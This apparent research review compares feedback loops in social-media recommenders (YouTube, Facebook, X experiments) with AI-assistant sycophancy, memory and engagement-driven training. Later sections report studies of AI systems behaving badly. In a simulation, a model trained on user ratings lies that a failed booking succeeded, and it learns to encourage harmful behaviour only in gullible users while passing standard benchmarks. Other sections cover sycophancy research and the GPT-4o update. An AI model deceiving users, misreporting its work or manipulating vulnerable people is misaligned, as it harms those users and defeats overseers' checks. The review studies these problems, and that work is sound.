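Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, experimented on YouTube itself. They recruited 2,142 frequent users, who installed a browser extension for four weeks, and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. During the second and third weeks, the extension secretly played news videos in a background tab for one group, one every ten minutes while the browser was open. The videos came from reliable outlets, half from the centre, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right. YouTube's recommender counted them as part of the person's viewing history. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third group saw no change.

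In the group with the background videos, news rose from 4.5% of the videos people chose to watch to 18.7%, and people watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. The banner, which told people to watch news, had no detectable effect. Offering people news changed what they watched, which is good evidence for the first two links in the chain, the offer and the click.

The background videos also made recommendations less partisan. On a scale where +1 is the far right, the average political recommendation to very conservative users fell from 0.35 to 0.24, and the average political video they watched fell from 0.59 to 0.46. They still chose videos well to the right of what YouTube recommended, as did the real viewers in the studies of bots and browsing records. This group did not use YouTube less, and the nudge had no detectable effect on how much they watched radical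 or conspiratorial channels.

Yu and colleagues describe a reinforcing feedback loop between recommendations and viewing. In their day-by-day analysis, a 1-percentage-point rise in the share of news among recommendations was associated with a 0.16-point rise in the share of news watched. A 1-point rise in the share watched was associated with only a 0.02-point rise in the share recommended. Multiplying the two gives 0.0032, so one trip around the loop returns about 0.3% of the initial increase, and the effect dies out almost at once.

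The first link may be stronger than that. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses this experiment as a benchmark for simulated users. It compares the treatment and control groups and finds that news rose by about 12 points in the feed and 16 points in viewing, so each point in the feed produced about 1.36 points in viewing. Even at that rate, one pass through the loop would return less than 3% of the original change. Neither calculation covers loops that take months to develop.

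More news had no detectable effect on political participation, polarization, support for democratic norms or the ability to tell true claims from false ones. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because Yu and colleagues related people's attitudes to how much news they had watched instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups. People who watch more news differ in other ways, which could hide a real effect or create a false one. The nudge also lasted only two weeks.

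### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that switched some users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. They spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

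A related experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber hypothesis directly. They first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. For the median user, just over half of the content came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and about 15% came from those with opposing politics. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Just 7% of what the median user saw was about politics.

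The researchers then pushed like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of their 23,377 participants for three months. The share of content from these sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, or from about 143 to 92 posts a day. Most of what replaced it came from politically neutral sources. Participants became more likely to click on or react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

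None of the eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed significantly. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also tested 272 combinations of subgroup and outcome and found no significant effect in any. The subgroups included people with extreme views and people who had started with mostly like-minded feeds.

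This null is much more informative than the ones from YouTube. With about 11,700 people per group, the formula above gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.037. Adjusting for people's earlier answers removed much of the variation between them, which lowered the figure for affective polarization to 0.019. But if a feed had shifted 1% of people by a full standard deviation, the effect would still have gone undetected. Detecting it with the same adjustments would take about 42,000 people per group.

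The experiment also only reduced like-minded content. Nyhan and colleagues chose not to increase it for ethical reasons, and they warn that doing so might polarize people even if reducing it does not make them less polarized.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During these experiments, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm several times around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes had distorted the comparison between the two feeds. They estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by roughly a quarter in the control condition, the ordinary algorithmic feed.

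The critics mainly challenged the finding that people saw more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed. The experiment had compared that feed with an emergency version of Facebook's algorithm, but a reader could conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. The original team stood by its result as an estimate for the algorithm running at the time, and pointed out that the paper had warned that other algorithms or periods might give different results.

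Both sides can be right, because the estimate is sound for those three months but is weak evidence about an ordinary year. The emergency changes matter for the null finding on attitudes if they made the algorithmic feed milder than usual, because the experiment would then have compared two fairly mild feeds and missed any harm the usual one does.

The criticism applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources. In its control group, the share of like-minded content stayed steady for all three months, so the gap between the two groups was real. The emergency changes could still have made the like-minded posts themselves less inflammatory in both groups.

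### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiments had already been using the algorithmic feed, often for years. If the algorithm had changed their views early on, turning it off for three months might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) were able to test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because in 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed.

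Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited active American users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, and about half of them switched to the algorithmic one. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them switched to the chronological one. The table gives the percentage-point difference between those who switched and those who didn't.

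| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations to the right (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change. The shift was mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views stayed about the same.

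A significant result in one group and a null in another do not prove that the groups differ, since the null may come from a lack of data. Here, though, the group that switched the algorithm off was three times as large, and its result was more precise. Its estimate on the same index was 0.02 to the right, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, by a rough calculation from the published figures. If turning the algorithm off had undone the effect of turning it on, the estimate should have been around −0.12, far outside that interval.

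### Why turning the algorithm off did not undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. The shares were 27% and 22% for posts by political activists, and 11% and 27% for posts from news organizations. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had about five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

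People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more of the conservative activists it showed them, and posts from accounts a person follows also appear in the chronological feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed ended up 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not unfollow anyone, so people who turned it off after years of use kept seeing many of the same accounts.

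This evidence covers the first four links in the chain on a real platform: the algorithm offered conservative content, people engaged with it, some of their opinions changed, and they changed whom they followed. It does not establish that following conservative activists changed people's opinions, because someone whose views have already changed may follow the activists for that reason. The analysis of chronological feeds also relies on the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end.

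The algorithm promoted conservative content to both Democrats and Republicans. Like YouTube's recommendations, it pulled everyone in the same direction instead of pushing each side further out, so this was not a runaway loop either. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the algorithm offered more extreme posts as people's views changed.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed to begin with. The 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had to select it themselves, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the groups to match on these characteristics did not change the results, but the groups might also have differed in ways the survey did not measure. The cleanest test would randomly assign an algorithm to new users of a platform.

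People who were switched to a chronological Facebook feed still followed the same accounts, which can explain why their attitudes didn't change. It can't explain the null finding on like-minded sources, because Nyhan and colleagues pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that people already followed. The experiment can't show whether those posts had little influence on attitudes in the first place or had an earlier influence that didn't fade within three months.

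### What engagement ranking promotes

X already favored right-wing content before Elon Musk bought it. When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users, with nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared this group with users who had the algorithm. They defined a party's amplification as how much further its politicians' tweets reached among users with the algorithm than among users without it, so an amplification of 100% means that the tweets reached twice as far.

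In six of the seven countries studied, Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. There was no sign that it favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties. This is large-scale evidence of a political lean and evidence against a general preference for extremes, but the experiment measured the reach of tweets, not what readers believed.

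The algorithm's choices also differ from what users say they want. Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, showed 806 Twitter users tweets from their own algorithmic and chronological feeds and asked about each one. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones.

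Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility but tended to show people more tweets they agreed with. Asking users what they want may therefore produce a calmer feed that is more of an echo chamber. The ratings record immediate reactions, so they don't show that anyone's feelings changed for long.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) tested whether hostile posts change how people feel about the other party. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X through software that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the software moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards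 the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

If people's answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points, this is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources would easily have detected. But that experiment barely changed how much hostility people saw. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of their feeds. The two results are compatible if the tone of political posts affects feelings towards the other party more than the posts' political leaning does. A researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain draws the same distinction, but warns that the election was at its most heated and that participants' feeds were already full of politics, so the effect may be smaller at other times.

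People who saw fewer hostile posts also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. A company that ranks by engagement would therefore have a commercial reason to keep those posts, even if nobody there wants users to hate each other. The news experiment on YouTube found no such drop in engagement, so whether engagement conflicts with users' interests depends on what a platform changes.

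### Effects that build up over years or reach everyone

A short experiment can miss an effect that accumulates. Imagine that each session on a platform moves a person by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, a tenth of the smallest effect that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect. If nothing wears off, 100 sessions would move the person by 0.2, which is a large change. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, the total never exceeds 0.02. The long-term effect depends heavily on how fast influence fades, which a 23-minute experiment can't measure.

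Prior exposure complicates the longer experiments. By 2020, the average Facebook user had spent years with the algorithm, so removing it for three months tests whether its effects are reversible. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in results for people who had joined Facebook more recently, which is some evidence against a large hidden effect from the early years, although few adults were new to Facebook by then.

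Experiments that randomly assign individuals also can't detect effects that reach everyone at once. Suppose that ranking by engagement leads politicians and creators to write angrier posts, and that these posts move the whole population by 0.2 standard deviations. A participant switched to a chronological feed still follows the same politicians and reads the same angry posts. Both groups have moved by 0.2, so the difference between them is zero. Influence between friends can hide an effect too, since a person whose feed has changed may talk to someone in the control group.

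Even paying people to leave a platform does not solve this, because they still live among people who use it. Leaving does remove more than a change in ranking does, though. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced votes for Trump, but not by enough to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

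Measuring effects on a whole society would require a platform to change its algorithm for entire towns or countries at different times, so that researchers could compare places instead of individuals. The study would need many places, because people in the same town share local news and politicians, so a thousand of them do not count as a thousand independent observations. It would also need the platform's cooperation, and companies rarely let outsiders decide when to release a product.

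## Which mechanisms held up, and which of them an assistant has

The least dramatic accounts of what recommenders do have held up best. Recommenders match content to people's views, supply extreme videos to people who want them, and promote posts that get a reaction. Researchers have looked for steady escalation towards extremes and mostly not found it. The table compares seven mechanisms with what an assistant could do. If an assistant has the parts for a mechanism, the mechanism could operate, but that doesn't show that it does.

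| Mechanism | Evidence from recommenders | Does an assistant have the parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation the longer someone follows suggestions | Mostly negative for YouTube since 2019, unknown before | Yes, but agreement alone does not escalate |
| Matching content to existing views | Well supported, though the match is partial | Yes, and it can match more closely |
| Serving people who already seek extreme content | Well supported | Yes, unless it refuses or argues |
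| Lasting changes, such as new follows | Supported by one experiment on X | Possibly, through memory |
| Rewarding what provokes a reaction | Well supported, with small measured effects on feelings | Yes, but the reaction is usually approval |
| Creators adapting to the ranking | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Mostly no, though developers adapt |
| Learning to change users so as to score better | Found in simulations only | Yes, also found in simulations only |

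### Escalation with depth

The audits of YouTube and Liu and colleagues' experiment with escalating videos gave this mechanism little support. A recommender can escalate only if somebody has made a video more extreme than the last. An assistant writes its own replies, so it can go a little further than the user just did and apply the point to the user's own life. But nothing seems to push it further, because training that rewards agreement rewards matching the user's position, which is a gain of 1.

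The gain would exceed 1 if people preferred replies that go further than they did. This is easy to imagine with personal grievances. Someone who writes that their sister was rude might rate a reply that calls her toxic higher than one that merely agrees she was rude. Developers who trained on such ratings would unintentionally produce an assistant that escalates.

### Matching people's views and serving those who seek extremes

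Recommenders match a user's politics about halfway, and they have to infer them from clicks. Assistants can respond to opinions that users state outright.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how five early assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta responded to signs of what a user thought. They asked for comments on the same argument with and without a statement that the user really liked or disliked it, and the comments became more positive or negative to match. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

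Later models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that were current between 2024 and early 2026 for "inappropriate agreement", or going along with a claim that calls for correction or qualification. The rate ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. This range suggests that sycophancy depends mainly on how a company trains its model, and that chatbots need not have much of it.

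The models also gave in more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34% on average) than when the user seemed open to it (14%). A person with a fixed false belief is therefore more likely to get agreement than someone who is still unsure.

On YouTube, the people who watched most of the extremist videos had usually subscribed to extremist channels. An assistant has no channels, but a user can ask it to defend almost any belief and get a defence written for them. The developer can train it to refuse, or to answer with objections. An assistant can address the particular reason the user gave and then the user's reply, while a recommender can only offer a video from the other side, made for a general audience.

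Conversations with assistants are also private. A false claim in a YouTube video may attract hostile comments, which researchers can study without YouTube's help. In a chat, only the user sees the false claim, and outsiders can learn about it only if the user or the company shares the conversation.

### Memory as the counterpart of a new follow

In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched on X's algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. A memory feature could have a similar lasting effect. If an assistant stores a belief that a user expressed in March, that belief can shape its answers in June, even if the user no longer holds it.

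To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of synthetic users, each making a false, contested or uncheckable claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

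The effect was weaker when a long conversation about maths and science separated the profile from the message, with agreement only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. Even without a profile, past conversations full of personal detail raised agreement by about 2 points, including when those conversations came from a different person.

This is good evidence that memory can increase sycophancy, but not yet evidence of a loop, because the researchers added each profile only once. In a loop, the assistant would agree, the user would become surer, the stored profile would record the stronger belief, and the assistant would then agree more readily. The profiles were also synthetic and neatly relevant, while a real memory may be sparse or out of date.

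### Rewarding what provokes a reaction

On Twitter, ranking by engagement favoured angry political posts. Developers of assistants also collect users' reactions, but a private conversation has no opponent to argue with. A user who gets angry is angry with the assistant, and will probably give a thumbs-down or leave. A company would want users to approve of the replies and keep writing, so the same mechanism would favour replies that please the user.

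*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta trains chatbots on such reactions. The chatbots are AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and the stated goal is to increase engagement. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict how users would react, and used two of the predictions to select replies for training: whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, and whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

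Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long tests on real users. The largest gain was a 19.4% increase in use of the characters among people who used them at all. The team's main checks on replies included false refusals, preachiness and emoji, but none measured agreement with false claims.

That omission doesn't show that the characters flattered anyone. A reply can be engaging because it is funny, and Meta credits part of the gains to generated images. Higher predicted approval also didn't always lead to more use. According to the model of users' preferences, one version's replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but use among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

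### How preference training can reward agreement

Preference training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit of agreeing. For example, when a user believes something false, the assistant could either agree or correct them.

1. People compare the two kinds of reply. Say they choose the agreeing one 60% of the time.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score, so that the gaps between scores reproduce people's choices. In the usual statistical model, the gap is the logarithm of the odds. Here it is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of agreement.
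3. Developers then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring replies without moving too far from the original model. A number β sets how hard they push.

If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another, the ideal result of the third step is

new odds of agreement = old odds × e^(β × gap).

An assistant that originally agreed 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5. If people had instead preferred the correction by 60% to 40%, the agreement rate at β = 5 would fall to about 3%. The same training can therefore make an assistant agree more or correct more, depending on which response people choose more often.

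Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more general versions of this result and test whether publicly available reward models favor agreement or correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

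Sharma and colleagues ran the first large study of what raters reward. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people had preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful replies. When the researchers optimized replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

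That analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, and agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two groups in the same dataset and two others. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

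For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the lean towards agreement depended on who was judging. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, which came from paid workers. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries, the lean was 2.3 points against agreement.

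This pattern roughly fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because they may believe the mistake it contains. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The conjecture matters here because a thumbs-up in a chatbot always comes from the person who wrote the question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

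OpenAI has described one case in which training on users' ratings probably contributed to a failure. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

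OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures success by user approval will tend to pass a model that seeks approval too much.

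OpenAI's account fits the steps above, but it is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI has not published an experiment that adds only the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from ratings.

### No outside creators

On YouTube, creators can become more extreme by catering to their keenest fans, even if the recommender only matches existing tastes. An assistant has no independent creators competing for attention, so it lacks this loop. Meta's characters are a partial exception, because users can create and share them. A user who wanted an audience for their characters could cater to fans in the same way.

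The developer can also follow an audience, as a creator does, by testing new versions on users. But a YouTuber can lose the moderate viewers and live on donations from the rest, while the developer of a general assistant also has to satisfy users such as students and accountants.

One model writes all of an assistant's answers, while thousands of people make the videos a recommender chooses from, so an assistant's mistakes spread faster and are easier to undo. YouTube needed most of 2019 to reduce recommendations of borderline videos because it was sorting through other people's work. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from the GPT-4o update by changing the model's system prompt on a Sunday night, then took about 24 hours to restore the old version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault that lasted a few days could still reach many of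 them.

### Learning to change the user

Simulated recommenders learned to change users' preferences when doing so increased their reward, but nobody has observed a real one doing this. The best evidence for chatbots also comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process. They note that companies train recommenders in much the same way.

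In one setting, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. In another, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking.

A third setting is the closest to Russell's warning. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could lead to higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to raise those ratings by leaving out the drawbacks, so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that an ordinary training method can find the strategy.

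The result with the widest implications came from therapy-like conversations in which only some users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model received a short description of each user, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

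Targeting outperforms the alternatives because it gets the best rating from every user. A model that encouraged everyone would get worse ratings from 98% of users, and one that encouraged nobody would get worse ratings from the other 2%. A test on average users would therefore not detect the problem. The targeting model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

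Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although it improved benchmark scores. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

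The users were simulated, and the researchers built in the reward for bad behaviour. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority of exploitable people is enough, and a small minority of real users would plausibly reward harmful encouragement. That is fair, but the experiment gives no estimate of how large that minority is or how well a real memory feature would identify it. Manipulation over long periods has also not been demonstrated. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and the model was not much more harmful than before.

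Long-term effects could still influence an assistant when companies choose between versions, as Krueger and colleagues showed for simulated recommenders. Meta's reinforcement learning optimizes one reply at a time, but the company judges each version by a week of engagement. *SAGE* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot, Ash, whose developers choose between versions mainly by whether users return the next day. Using such measures, companies could choose a version that made people more dependent even if nobody trained it to.

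To guard against this, Ash's developers first exclude any version that does worse on tests for safety and sycophancy, and clinicians review the candidates. The developers defend retention as a measure because people who use Ash more tend to show greater improvement in symptoms of depression, though people who are getting better may be more willing to continue. Selection is also much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, because each round has at most three candidates rather than 20 learners.

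### What has changed in training since 2025

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and give more weight to expert testers. These changes address the mistake of April 2025. They would be less effective against a model that flatters only a few people, unless the tests include people like them.

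*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. The researchers took three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on every version. Models that had learned to imitate example replies, but had not yet had any preference training, already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons (by an average of 4.2 points), lowered it in four and left it the same in one.

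Shapira and colleagues' theory would predict this mixture of rises and falls if the reward favours agreement on some questions and correction on others. The largest rise after the imitation stage came during a final stage that rewards answers a program can check, rather than from training on examples or preferences. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose by almost 12 points during that stage, and the reason is unclear.

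The finding does not rule out preference training as a cause of assistants' tendency to agree with users. Companies may optimize harder for preferences than the developers of these models did. The example replies can also come from older assistants, since OpenAI says it uses ideal responses written by "humans or existing models". A new assistant could then learn to agree from an older one that had learned it from ratings. Yang and colleagues recommend cleaning up both the examples and the preferences, which would help in either case.

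Developers now also use language models as judges in place of some human raters. This avoids raters who share the user's mistake, but the judge's instructions can introduce another bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

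The researchers then trained a small model with judges that followed such instructions. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. This gap of 3 points had grown steadily from 0.3 points near the start. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they were likely to produce it. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

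A more direct remedy is to subtract points whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. But the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may teach the model kinds of agreement that the detector misses, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact.

### Subscriptions, advertising and personal agents

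Whether companies use these remedies depends partly on how they make money. YouTube earns more from advertising when people watch for longer. A subscriber to an assistant pays the same fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses. Subscriptions therefore reward a company for keeping customers, but not for making their conversations longer. The company still has a reason to please people, since few will renew a subscription to a product they dislike.

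Advertising brings assistants closer to YouTube's position. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion at the end of August. The company's finance chief said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The $3 billion figure projects a seasonal peak over a whole year.

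Even at that peak, ads bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user. The cheapest paid plan, Go, launched in the United States at $8 a month (Willison, 2026), or $96 a year. One new Go subscriber brings in about as much as the ads shown to 38 average users. For now, OpenAI gains more by persuading a free user to pay than by prolonging that user's conversations, though this is changing quickly.

The ads appear on the free and Go plans but not on the more expensive ones. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day, as OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains. The company promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users can't check this because they can't see how the company trains the model.

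A feedback loop could arise even if OpenAI keeps that promise. An answer can be free of any advertiser's influence and still come from a model that the company has tuned to keep people chatting. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude will carry no ads, argues that even clearly separate ads create an incentive to increase how much time people spend and how often they return. It adds that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a commercial interest in saying so, but Tufekci made the same argument about YouTube.

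The way ChatGPT selects ads may strengthen the incentive to prolong conversations. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what the user intends from several turns of conversation before an auction picks the ad. A longer conversation is worth more to advertisers if it makes that intention clearer. However, this would reward keeping someone talking about a purchase, and we can infer little from it about politics or delusions.

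Companies also sell personal agents, which carry out errands through a user's accounts. A good agent saves its owner time, so a company is more likely to measure success by how often people return and how many tasks they hand over than by time spent. Flattery is less useful when a user can check the result, such as whether a flight was booked. The greater risk is that the agent hides its failures, as the model did in the booking simulation because users punished it for admitting them. An agent that handles someone's email and shopping also collects far more personal information for its memory than a chat window does.

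How strongly any of these businesses rewards flattery depends on whether flattered users come back more often. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that people in experiments have rated flattering replies as better and more trustworthy, but high ratings don't show that users will renew a subscription. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former officials of US consumer protection agencies proposed asking AI companies whether they had compared flattering and non-flattering versions for their effect on growth, retention and paid conversions. A company could measure that effect with an ordinary product test.

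## Tests of chatbot replies and experiments on their users

Researchers audit assistants much as they audited YouTube. They have a model talk with a simulated user, or give it a real person's chat history, and record its replies. These audits show how an assistant replies to people but not how it affects them. To measure the effects, researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a copy of a model instructed to flatter them or one instructed to argue with them. This is much easier than changing someone's social media feed, so many such experiments already exist, though nearly all are short.

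### The politics of chatbots' answers

Audits disagree about whether assistants moderate their users' politics or adapt to them. In March 2026, Financial Times data journalist Burn-Murdoch published *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, for which he tested popular chatbots on questions about policy and society. He found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards the views of experts. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. Any of them would therefore moderate a hardline conservative, but a centrist would move slightly right with Grok and slightly left with the others.

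The users were simulated. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reports that their opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. According to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users and discuss politics with each chatbot. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's.

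This is the gain formula with a = 0.2. If a user at 0.9 talks to a chatbot whose answers are at 0.3, the formula puts the user at 0.78 afterwards. The analysis measured how extreme the chatbots' answers were but assumed that people would move towards them.

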